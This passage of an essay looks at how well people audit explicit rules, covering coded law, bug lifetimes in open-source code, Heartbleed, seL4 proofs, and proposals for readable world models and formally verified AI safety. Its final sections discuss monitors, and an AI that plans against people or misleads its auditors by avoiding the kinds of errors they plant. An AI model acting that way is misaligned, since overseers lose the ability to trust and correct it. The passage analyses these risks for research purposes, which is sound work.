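Merigoux and colleagues tested auditing directly in a small experiment. They gave 18 French law students with no programming experience the Catala code for part of an American tax provision, with one planted error, a reversed "less than or equal to" sign. After ten minutes of reading and fifteen of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Only two of those seven had spotted the error. The researchers call this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and suggest that the students were unfamiliar with American tax law. Still, five people vouched for faulty code that was short enough to read in ten minutes. Experienced tax lawyers would probably do better, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with them.

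The automatic tests catch a different set of errors. Goutagny and colleagues planted 20 faults in the housing benefit code, and their program found all of them, taking about half a second each on average. But every fault left some household with no answer or with two conflicting ones. If a programmer had typed 15 per cent instead of 10, the program would have reported nothing, because every household would still have received exactly one answer.

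Robodebt's averaging also gives exactly one answer for each person, so this kind of search would not have flagged it. Placing the line that divides by 26 beside the legal text on fortnightly income would have made the mismatch easier for a lawyer to see, but the department's lawyers had seen it anyway. The payday problem would also have passed, because the code would have matched the regulations. A generated test might have included a claimant with two paydays in one period, but somebody would still have had to notice that the result was unfair.

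Translating law into code is also slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to code about 15 per cent of one section of the US tax code, though that section is known to be difficult. The system that let Americans file their taxes directly with the government cost at least $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to *Law And Order* (2026), which proposes that language models do some of the translation.

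Most checks of coded law compare it with something the administration produced. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reviews earlier projects and finds that they used official code, official test cases or calculators, but never independent records of what happened to real people under successive versions of the law. Checking a coded version of Robodebt against the department's own system would have wrongly confirmed that it was correct. The fault would have shown up in a comparison with payslips, which the agency already had the legal power to request from employers.

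## How much does readable source code help those who audit it?

The law students who checked Catala code had only a few minutes of code to read. Professional programmers audit far longer texts. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on phones, servers and many other devices, has tens of millions of lines. People wrote this code, named its parts and added comments, and anyone may read it. A program's lines are instructions, so they are harder to follow than a statement such as "every dog is a mammal". Large software projects keep a dated record of every change, and a public catalogue lists many of their errors. Researchers can combine the two to measure how long a mistake survived in code that anyone could read.

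### How long flaws last

Most of the measurements concern vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The catalogue gives each one a number called a CVE identifier. The date of the repair is easy to find, but the date when the flaw entered the code is not, because nobody noticed it at the time. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated it from the dates of the lines that each repair touched. Suppose a repair made in January 2018 touches four lines, three from January 2012 and one from January 2016. The weighted average is January 2013, which gives an estimated lifetime of five years. An earlier method, by Li and Paxson, used the most recent date and would give two years.

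The researchers compared both methods with 1,171 flaws whose origin people had already traced. On average the earlier method came out 347 days too short and the new one 117 days too long. Any single estimate could easily be off by two years, so only the averages are reliable. These are some of the results for about 5,400 flaws in 11 open-source projects:

| Project | Mean lifetime of a flaw | Median |
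|---|---|---|
| Chromium (web browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox (web browser) | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (network monitoring) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All 11 projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

Studies using other methods also found that flaws last for years. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) calculated the shortest and longest possible lifetimes of 549 Android flaws, which averaged 883 and 1,350 days. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, estimated in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that flaws take about four years to detect, though it warned that its method probably overstates the time.

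Ordinary faults are found sooner. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20* (Qu, 2026) covers 125,183 faults in the Linux kernel for which the programmer who made the fix had named the change that caused the fault. These faults lasted 2.1 years on average. Half were fixed within about eight months, but 13.5 per cent lasted more than five years. Only 158 of the 125,183 had a CVE identifier, which probably explains most of the difference from the 4.7 years in the table, since faults that programmers catch before the next release seldom get one.

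Qu also reports that the share of faults found within a year rose from 0 per cent for those introduced in 2010 to 69 per cent for those introduced in 2022. Some of this may be real progress, but the 0 per cent is hard to believe. Programmers in 2010 probably did not yet name the responsible change in their repairs, so the quick repairs would be missing from the data. Alexopoulos and colleagues found the opposite trend for vulnerabilities, whose average age at repair rose by about 43 days a year.

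A rising age could be good news, if programmers were clearing out old flaws and adding few new ones. In that case the mix of young and old flaws should have changed, and it did not. In every period the lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, the same curve that describes radioactive decay. With a mean of 4.1 years, this implies that about 22 per cent of the remaining flaws come to light each year, and that a flaw which has gone unnoticed for six years is no more likely to be found in the next year than one from last month. (The calculation covers only flaws that somebody eventually found, so it says nothing about those still hidden.)

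Code that changed only to fix flaws would become safer, because it would lose some flaws each year and gain none. Some evidence supports this. In all four projects where Alexopoulos and colleagues made the comparison, the code they traced flaws to was younger than the code as a whole. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed the operating system OpenBSD for 22 years and found that it became less vulnerable, although its developers did not necessarily write safer code than before. Greater size has the opposite effect. According to *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), an earlier study by Wedel and colleagues found that the amount of code was the most important factor in how long a defect lasted.

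### A missing check

The best-known of these flaws, Heartbleed, was in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their connections. One of its features lets a computer test whether the computer at the other end is still responding. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back.

If the message is "hello", the stated length should be 5. An attacker could send "hello" and state a length of 60,000. OpenSSL then copied 60,000 bytes, starting at the "h", so the reply contained "hello" followed by the next 59,995 bytes of the server's memory. Those bytes could include other people's passwords or the secret key that protected the whole site. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24 to 55 per cent of popular websites with encryption were vulnerable. The repair took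 only a few lines, which make OpenSSL ignore any message whose stated length is greater than its real length.

The Heartbleed flaw entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the code, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later with a testing tool. The flaw had existed for 811 days when Mehta found it, less than a third of the average lifetime of OpenSSL's flaws.

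The faulty function lacked a check, so a reader could have gone through every line without finding one that was wrong. The code read the stated length, set aside memory for the reply and copied the message, as it was supposed to. To find the flaw, the reader had to ask whether anything compared the stated length with the real one, then confirm that no other part of the program did. Auditors of SNOMED CT had the same trouble finding missing links.

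Vulnerabilities often come from missing checks. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* examined 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 projects and found that programmers mostly removed them by adding code that checks the input. It also found that, on average, at least four separate changes contributed to a vulnerability. This makes vulnerabilities harder to catch in code review, the usual practice of having a second programmer read each change before the project accepts it, because a change may be harmless until a later one builds on it.

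Durumeric and colleagues, who were experts, made a related mistake in a short program they wrote to search the internet for servers with this kind of flaw. The program recorded each server as safe until a test showed otherwise, so a server whose test timed out stayed recorded as safe. They noticed only when they compared several scans, and estimated that the program had missed between 6.5 and 10.5 per cent of cases.

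### Tests, types and automatic checks

In *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014), Wheeler notes that OpenSSL's developers already had several people review changes and used various tools to look for flaws. He goes through the usual safeguards and explains why each failed to catch Heartbleed.

Programmers mostly test whether a program handles correct input properly, and every correct heartbeat message states its true length. A test with a false length would have exposed the flaw, but somebody had to think of it, because nobody can try every input. Wheeler calculates that testing every possible sum of two 64-bit numbers would take one processor about 13.5 sextillion years. Measuring how much of the code the tests run would not have helped either, because this can reveal lines that no test has reached but not lines that are missing.

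Static analysis tools check code for known patterns of error without running it. One such tool, Coverity, reported 151 defects in OpenSSL but missed Heartbleed. The computer scientist John Regehr reviewed some of the 151 and praised how clearly Coverity explained each one, even when the reasoning ran through several functions. Synopsys' *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis* describes a new rule, written afterwards by the company behind Coverity, that does detect the flaw. Other commercial tools also missed it. One of them could find it if the user turned on a slower analysis for the right part of the code, but Wheeler doesn't count this because anyone who knows the right part has little need of a tool.

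Wheeler's main explanation is that OpenSSL's code was extremely complex, with so many functions calling one another indirectly that the tools could not follow a value from the network to where the program used it. He recommends simplifying code for both tools and people. This is evidence that global readability matters to programs as well, since a tool that can process millions of lines may still fail to follow one value through complex code.

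Type checks work differently, because they rule out a whole class of errors without anyone having to look for them. Heartbleed was possible because a program written in C can read past the end of a message into unrelated memory. In many newer languages the program would have stopped with an error, so the flaw would have caused crashes instead of leaking keys. Type checks do not catch a program that does the wrong thing with data it is allowed to read.

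All of these flaws were accidents. Deliberate flaws are harder to find, because an author can choose ones that reviewers and tools are likely to miss.

### What a dated and readable text makes possible

Explicit code helps a great deal once somebody has noticed a flaw. *The Secret Life of CVEs* reports a median of 34 days to create a patch, far less than the years that flaws go undiscovered.

One of the oldest faults in Qu's collection shows how much a programmer can reconstruct. The Linux kernel keeps a table of network connections and counts how many parts of the system are using each entry. It deletes an entry when the count reaches zero. When a function that lists the table has to pause, it adds one to the count of the entry where it stopped, so that the entry will still be there when it resumes. If the function paused twice at the same entry, it added two and later subtracted only one,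 so the count never reached zero and a clean-up routine could wait forever. The function needed to check whether it had already counted that entry.

The fault entered the kernel in August 2006 and stayed until August 2025. Reproducing it took about 20 minutes of running a particular test script in a loop. When Florian Westphal repaired it, he could name the exact change that caused it, which was another programmer's fix for a different problem. He could add the check without retraining anything or disturbing the rest of the kernel, a kind of repair nobody can make to a model that stores facts as learned vectors.

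The history also shows people changing code that they did not fully understand. In 2015 somebody introduced a fault that made the kernel release the same piece of memory twice. About a year later, a programmer removed the fault while tidying up the function that contained it, apparently without recognising it as a security problem. Six months after that, a change that added a feature brought the fault back, and within another month somebody repaired it deliberately. Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that users who install only critical repairs would have kept the flaw throughout, because nobody issued a warning with the first removal.

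Repairs can also be incomplete. In January 2024 a kernel developer noticed that one function did not check whether the lengths of several fields added up to the right total. He could not make the kernel crash, but added a check anyway. A year later, a security researcher found a way around the check. The developer had correctly seen the problem by reading the code, but could not work out all the ways the program might reach that point.

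### Proof and its price

People can prove that a small program meets its specification, which is better than searching it for flaws. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, did this for an operating system kernel of 8,700 lines of C. They wrote an abstract specification of what each operation should do, then a more detailed one of how. They proved that the detailed specification agrees with the abstract one and that the C code agrees with the detailed one, so the code agrees with the abstract specification. A program called Isabelle checked every step of the proof.

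The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, compares this with about 60,000 lines for the machine-checked proof of the four colour theorem, a result about colouring maps. No member of the team could keep the whole proof in mind, but its correctness doesn't depend on that because Isabelle checks it. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20, of which 11 went on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and methods.

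Proving that the C code was correct uncovered 144 defects. Earlier, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered only 16. Most of the 144 were simple, such as typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that somebody had forgotten to update. In one case, the hardware used a particular value to signal that there was no interrupt (a request for the processor's attention). Most of the code tested for that value, but one line tested for a different one. That line was easy to understand, and it would have looked correct to a reader who did not remember the other tests. Klein and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing may miss more obvious faults than people expect, as well as subtle ones.

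According to the seL4 project's website, nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code since 2009. The project has an interest in this claim, but it also lists defects found in versions of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover, and in each of the things assumed to be correct in the proof, such as the start-up code and the behaviour of the hardware. The same people wrote the verified and unverified parts with similar care, which suggests that the proof explains the difference.

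Even when code has been proven to match its specification, someone has to read the specification, because, as Klein and colleagues admit, it may not describe what users want. The specification is simpler than the C code and about a third as long when both are written in the same notation, but it is still thousands of lines. A similar proof for Robodebt's software could have confirmed that it averaged people's wages as its designers intended, but not that averaging was the right method.

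Changes are expensive too. The cost of redoing the proof depended on how far a change reached:

- After a small optimisation that did not alter the kernel's behaviour, the extra work was roughly proportional to the size of the change.
- A new operation that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove.
- Adding interrupts and separate memory spaces for programs took several months to write and between one and a half and two person-years to prove. The change affected 12 per cent of the existing prototype code and added another 37 per cent, and redoing the proof cost about a third of all the effort spent on it until then.

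The last kind of change took so much work because the proof rests on more than 150 invariants, statements that must remain true whatever the kernel does. One is that every reference in use points to an object of the expected type. A new feature must preserve every existing invariant, and if it requires new ones, all the existing features must preserve those too. This is the same problem of interacting rules, but the proof forces someone to consider every interaction. By 2022, the proofs covered more properties and several kinds of processor and had passed a million lines, according to *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022).

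At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a proof for ten million lines would take more than 12,000 person-years, about six times Liu's estimate for the whole of Cyc. It would probably take even more, because a larger program has more features that could break each invariant. Klein and colleagues thought a second kernel would take them about half the effort of the first, but at that rate ten million lines would still take thousands of person-years. The seL4 team limited the effort by making the kernel small and choosing a design that was easy to reason about. Much of what other kernels include, such as the software that operates devices, runs outside seL4 as ordinary programs without a proof.

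### Code that nobody was reading

The parts of the Linux kernel are written mostly in the same language and under the same review rules, but faults last longer in some parts than in others. In Qu's data, faults in the software for CAN bus, a network used mainly in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average. Faults lasted 1.4 years in graphics software and 1.1 years in BPF, a feature that lets users run small programs inside the kernel. Qu suggests that testing explains the difference, since automatic tools test graphics and BPF heavily while few people test CAN bus. Qu did not check this, and some kinds of code may simply be harder. But if Qu is right, the amount of attention code gets matters a great deal, even when the code is about equally readable.

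OpenSSL fits this explanation. According to Wheeler, only one person was working on it full time when Heartbleed came to light, although a large part of the internet depended on it. Anyone could have read the code, but a company that used it had little reason to pay for an audit that would benefit everybody else. Similarly, if the owners of a large knowledge base publish every line, outsiders will probably look at the parts they care about, and the rest may go unread for years.

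Programs that read code could reduce the work of auditing. Qu built one, VulnBERT, on top of CodeBERT, a language model trained on source code. When a programmer submits a change, VulnBERT estimates the risk that it introduces a fault. On its own, CodeBERT was almost useless for this, because it flagged 48 per cent of the harmless changes. Qu thinks it had learned superficial signs, such as that long changes are dangerous. VulnBERT also uses 51 features that Qu chose by hand, such as whether a change adds to a count without subtracting from it. Trained on data up to 2023 and tested on changes from 2024, it caught 92.2 per cent of those known to have introduced a fault and flagged only 1.2 per cent of the others.

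Qu reports that 98.7 per cent of the flagged changes were really faulty, but about half of all the changes in the test must have been faulty. As with Wikidata's vandalism detectors, a larger share of the warnings is false when faults are rarer. If one change in ten were faulty, roughly nine in ten warnings would be right, which would still be very good. The figures come from the program's own developer, on the blog of a venture capital fund, so somebody else needs to confirm them.

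The test also depends on which faults people had already found. A change from 2024 counts as harmless if nobody had traced a fault to it by January 2026, but by Qu's figures many faults take longer than that to surface. Some of the "false alarms" may be real discoveries, and the test may not have counted some of the faults the program missed. The program was trained on faults that people had noticed, so it may overlook kinds nobody has noticed yet. Qu also warns that the program cannot catch logic errors that don't show in the wording of the code, or faults that span several files.

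Qu ran the program on the 2006 change that caused the 19-year fault in the connection table, and it gave a risk of 72 per cent. The training data extends past 2006, so it may have included the change, labelled as faulty. Even if it did not, a warning would only have prompted a reviewer to look harder at the removal of one line that subtracted from a count. The reviewer would still have had to work out that the function could pause twice at the same entry.

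## Would an AI system's world model be readable if it were written as explicit statements?

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what will happen, including what would happen if the system took some action. A neural network stores any world model it has in its learned numbers. Some researchers hope that a program could instead learn a world model made of explicit statements, such as "rain makes the pavement wet", which people could check before the system acted on them. Nearly all the systems described so far contain statements that people wrote and named. A program that learned its own statements would also have to come up with the names, or do without them.

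### What the labels contribute

John Wentworth thinks that names are the main reason why explicit models look readable at all. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* uses a small causal diagram of the kind associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both the rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The argument has roughly four steps:

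1. The calculations do not depend on the labels. A program would do the same sums whatever the nodes were called.
2. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal symbols to things in the world.
3. To find out whether a node labelled "tree" really tracks trees, one therefore has to ignore the label and work out the node's meaning from scratch.
4. People are no better at doing this for a node in a diagram than for a neuron in a neural network.

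Wentworth concludes that explicit models are no more interpretable than neural networks. He adds that with a neural network, people at least know they don't understand it.

We can test this by replacing the labels with random strings and adding numbers. Suppose K2 is true on half of all days and M9, independently, on a fifth, and T4 is true exactly when at least one of them is. T4 is then true on 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60 per cent of days, and on those days the chance of M9 is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. If we then learn that K2 is true, the chance of M9 falls back to a fifth, because K2 alone is enough to make T4 true.

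A reader can work all this out without knowing what the strings mean, so the unlabelled model passes the prediction test as long as the questions also use the strings. It fails the other two tests. To judge whether a fifth is a sensible figure, a reader must know whether M9 is rain and where the pavement is. The same numbers would fit Wentworth's other example, a model of his sleep, if K2 were a hot room, M9 a day without exercise and T4 a bad night. Tracing a wrong conclusion back to its cause also requires judging whether each step is true, which a reader can't do without knowing what M9 stands for.

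Wentworth is right that the labels matter a great deal to the reader and make no difference to the engine. However, his definition of interpretability is too narrow, because it covers what the symbols stand for and leaves out how they combine. Doctors knew what every link meant in a 40,000-link diagnostic network, but the way the links combined made it hard to follow. The step in his argument about nodes and neurons is also disputable, and most of the replies to his post are about it.

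### Wiring, structure and size

Someone who builds the pavement model by hand can connect "season" to a calendar and "sprinkler" to a sensor on the valve. Anyone can check those connections, and users will notice if the model reports rain on dry days. A neural network might instead learn to override the valve sensor when other evidence disagrees. That could make it more accurate, but it would leave people unsure what the "sprinkler" value means.

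This is a good reply for small hand-built models, but in large ones meanings drift even when people chose the labels. Wikidata's editors used a property meant for transport stops to record which way blood flows in veins. Wentworth extended his argument to large computer programs, where variables often stop matching what they supposedly represent. In the Heartbleed bug, for example, the variable for a message's length held whatever length the sender claimed. The reply is weaker for a learned model, because no builder has connected its symbols to anything.

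Another exchange concerned a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. One commenter considered it interpretable because anyone who reads the rule can tell that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth answered that he would call it uninterpretable, since people who take it to represent trees will be misled. By the tests used here the commenter is right, because the reader can foresee a failure. But the reader does this by ignoring the name "tree detector" and reading the rule, which is what Wentworth recommends.

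Other replies argued that it helps to know which algorithm the engine runs. If researchers found that a neural network was running a known algorithm for calculating probabilities on an enormous Bayesian network, they would regard this as great progress even if they couldn't read the Bayesian network. Someone who builds the system as a Bayesian network knows this from the start. Wentworth called this a decent argument and accepted it at least in part. The argument still holds when the labels are random strings, because the results of an exact calculation follow the laws of probability whatever K2 and M9 stand for. The advantage shrinks when builders give up exactness for speed, as the builders of QMR-DT did with sampling and Cyc's did with more than 1,100 special modules.

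Explicit models may also be much smaller than deep learning models, but still too large to read. In a reply, someone who appears to be the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes supposes that deep learning needs N unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and an explicit probabilistic program needs only M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the explicit program is obviously easier to read. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but nobody could read either. At one part a second, a person would need about 32,000 years for the smaller model and 32 million for the larger.

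A learned explicit model might not be smaller. Another participant expected it to be smaller only where people already understand the process, as in physics, or where the data are too noisy to support a detailed model. Results on knowledge graphs give this doubt some support. AnyBURL learned about 22 rules for every fact in its training data, while TransE used fewer than two numbers per fact on a closely related graph.

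A researcher in probabilistic programming offered three large explicit models as counterexamples: the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator called GLEAMviz. No one person understands all of any one of them, but people can read and extend them. However, people wrote all three by hand, about subjects that already had good theories. Byrnes is worried about a learned model of everything, which would include everyday facts (tyres are usually black), social conventions about clothes, and hunches about which technique to try on a maths problem. He doubts that anyone could attach English labels to the intuitions a leading physicist uses when thinking about mathematics.

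### A readable model as a reference

Byrnes expects future AI systems to build world models that grow to terabytes and contain concepts that people would need years of study to understand, if they could understand them at all. He still sees a use for readable models. In December 2021 he proposed paying Cycorp to publish Cyc, and a few months later, in *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, he widened this to funding teams to build and publish readable world models. When he restated the idea in January 2026, he said he had no special attachment to Cyc and would be happy for machine learning to do the job if it could do it better and more cheaply.

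He has three uses in mind:

- An AI system could start from the readable model instead of learning everything from scratch. Byrnes fears that a system in the early stages of learning might plan against people's interests while its developers were still shaping its preferences.
- The readable model could supply precise labels. "Friend" has an ordinary sense and a Quaker sense, and a knowledge base like Cyc would give each its own entry. Researchers could then look for the patterns inside the AI system that correspond to each entry.
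- It could be a reference for what the parts of the learned model mean, so that people could make well-founded claims about what the system is trying to do.

Byrnes gives the project three stars out of five. He thinks there is perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the developers of future systems would not use even an excellent readable model, or would find it only marginally better than a mediocre one. He gives five stars to a related problem, proving anything at all about the meaning of entries in a learned world model, though he admits it may be unsolvable.

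His original proposal included checking the matches between the two models by testing whether the AI system agrees with the readable model's statements about the matched concepts. Suppose researchers link the entry "cup" to some pattern in the system, and the system agrees that water falls out of an upside-down cup. It would also agree if the pattern stood for buckets. Only facts that are true of cups and false of buckets can separate the two, so the check works only if the readable model includes such facts. A disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the link may be wrong, the readable model may be wrong, or the system may contain knowledge that people lack. And a concept that no human has thought of will have no entry to match.

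### Guaranteed safety relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of a world model, in which the AI system itself may remain unreadable. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a verifier checks the system, or each output it proposes, against a safety specification, which is a formal description of acceptable effects. The verifier uses a separate world model to predict what each output would cause. It then produces a proof that the specification is met, or a limit on the probability of harm. Either result holds only if the world model is right, so they want people to be able to inspect that model.

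The scale starts with no world model, followed by an opaque learned simulator, then a learned model that researchers test by checking whether it gives enough weight to established human theories. The next two levels are a model that experts have fully audited and one proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. The highest level needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

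People have written adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for systems that deal with human users or the economy. They suggest, among other options, that language models write the world model as probabilistic programs, which are programs that include chance. If the language models learned from code that people wrote, the programs might be readable by default. Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be the main difficulty. The names in such programs would probably be sensible, but each would still be a guess about what the code represents, so Wentworth's argument would fully apply.

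They also doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and they suggest giving up some accuracy. A model can include a range of things people might do without predicting which one they will do. Suppose the only rule about pedestrians in a delivery robot's world model is that they may move in any direction at up to three metres a second. If the verifier shows that the robot avoids a collision with any pedestrian moving within that limit, nobody has to model what the pedestrian wants, and an auditor has one number to check. This is probably the proposal's best idea for readability, because a cautious model can be far shorter than a precise one.

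Cautious assumptions make the system less useful. Many people can run faster than three metres a second, but if the auditor raises the assumed top speed to ten, the robot may never be able to cross a busy square. For an AI system that gives advice, "the user might do anything" is a safe assumption, but the verifier would then approve almost nothing. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, asked how anyone could produce a sound model of this kind for human psychology.

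Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. But the formula requires an estimate of ε, an overall error rate of the kind that years of audits have not established for SNOMED CT.

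Critics have focused on this gap between the model and the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality well enough. He would rather spend the time thinking directly about what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers had guarantees that the lander's software would run as designed, but none about the physical landing or the effects of a failed transistor. The proof for the seL4 kernel has the same limit, since it also assumes that the hardware works.

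*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that any guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" may be correct even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a cautious backup system when the two diverge. The post also argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one states them openly.

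Stating an assumption openly helps only if somebody challenges it and others act on the challenge. Robodebt's assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight was explicit from the start. The monitor is a better safeguard because it works even if nobody has read the model correctly. But it detects an error only after events depart from the prediction, when a cautious backup may be too late to prevent the harm.

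Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated plans reliably, it must be possible to build accurate world models. Even if they are right, people might not be able to read those models, because the planner's own model could be accurate and consist entirely of unlabelled numbers.

The work has since moved towards problems where the gap is smaller. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when he wrote the paper, runs a programme based on these ideas. In November 2025, ARIA said it was changing the programme's course because it now expected AI to change society sooner and so wanted results sooner, and because feedback comes much faster in information technology than elsewhere (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a sharper focus on mathematical tools and cybersecurity, alongside existing work on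 models of medicine supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the tools should let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work and help people collaborate with those agents.

These priorities make sense because much of the "world" that the verifier has to model for a program is other code, which people can inspect exactly. For the same reason, success with programs would be limited evidence that experts could audit a learned model of an economy or a human body. Nobody appears to have published a full expert audit of a large world model written by a machine.

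### Which lessons carry over

Some of the problems with hand-built systems would also arise if the statements were learned. If a learned model of the pavement left out snow, none of its statements would be false, so an auditor would have to think of snow to notice the omission, just as reviewers of OpenSSL had to think of a missing check. Rules would also interact in a learned model, and a false statement could keep producing correct answers until a new case arose.

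The tools that find the few assertions behind a wrong conclusion would also work on a learned model, as long as it uses a monotonic logic. But most of the proposals use probabilities. In QMR-DT, an observation can shift the probability of many diseases at once, and a wrong diagnosis may come from hundreds of slightly wrong numbers. An error in such a system may not be traceable to a few statements.

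Hand-built systems have advantages that a learned one might lack. People chose the names in them to be understood, and an expert can often give the reason for a rule. A programmer who repairs the Linux kernel can often look up who changed a line and why. A learning program could record which data led to each statement, but that wouldn't show what anyone meant by it. Retraining might also replace millions of statements at once, and auditors would then have to start over.

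The many editors of SNOMED CT do not always treat similar cases alike. A model learned by a single program could be easier to audit in this respect. If the program were consistent, an auditor who found one faulty pattern could search for every other use of it. It is unknown whether real learning programs would be this consistent.

*Research Agenda* proposes building a world model separately from any AI agent. The goal is a symbolic model about as hard to interpret as a vast codebase combined with a physics textbook, which would be much easier to interpret than a neural network. But half of the security flaws studied in 11 open-source projects lasted about three years or more, even though programmers could read the code.

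### Language models as readers

The 32,000-year figure assumes a human reader. Language models read much faster, so they could go through every statement and pass the suspicious ones to people.

Suppose a world model has ten million statements, 1 per cent of them false, and a language model flags 90 per cent of the false statements and 2 per cent of the true ones. It would flag 90,000 false statements and 198,000 true ones. At a minute each, people could check these in 4,800 hours, or less than three years of one person's work, while reading all ten million statements would take about 167,000 hours. The rates are invented, but even somewhat worse ones would still save most of the work. For a trillion statements, the same rates would produce almost 29 billion flags, and people could check only a sample.

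Language models could also help find missing statements, which is where logical tools are weakest. A language model trained on many texts about pavements may well point out that the world model never mentions snow. This would work less well for subjects where the world model contains knowledge that is missing from both people and the texts language models learn from.

Wentworth's test would also take much less work. Researchers could replace every label with a random string, give a language model the structure and some data, and ask it what each node stands for. If it identified M9 as rain without having seen the word, that would be independent evidence for the label. If the labels were left in place, the model might accept them without checking, as a person would.

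Agreement between machines can mislead, however. If the same language model wrote and reviewed the world model, or if two models were trained on the same texts, they would tend to share mistakes, like websites that copy a date from the same biography. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little error. This tests whether the translation is faithful but gives little evidence that the theory is true, since a mistaken statement such as "Julia is a son of Ruth" would pass.

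A person can check a language model's report that a particular statement is false by reading the statement and looking for evidence, but has no comparable way to check its report that the other 9.7 million are fine, because its grounds for that are in its own unreadable numbers. An experimenter could plant known errors and count how many the language model finds, but this would measure only how well it finds the kinds of errors the experimenter thought to plant. An AI system that wrote the world model and had some reason to mislead its auditors could avoid those kinds of errors.
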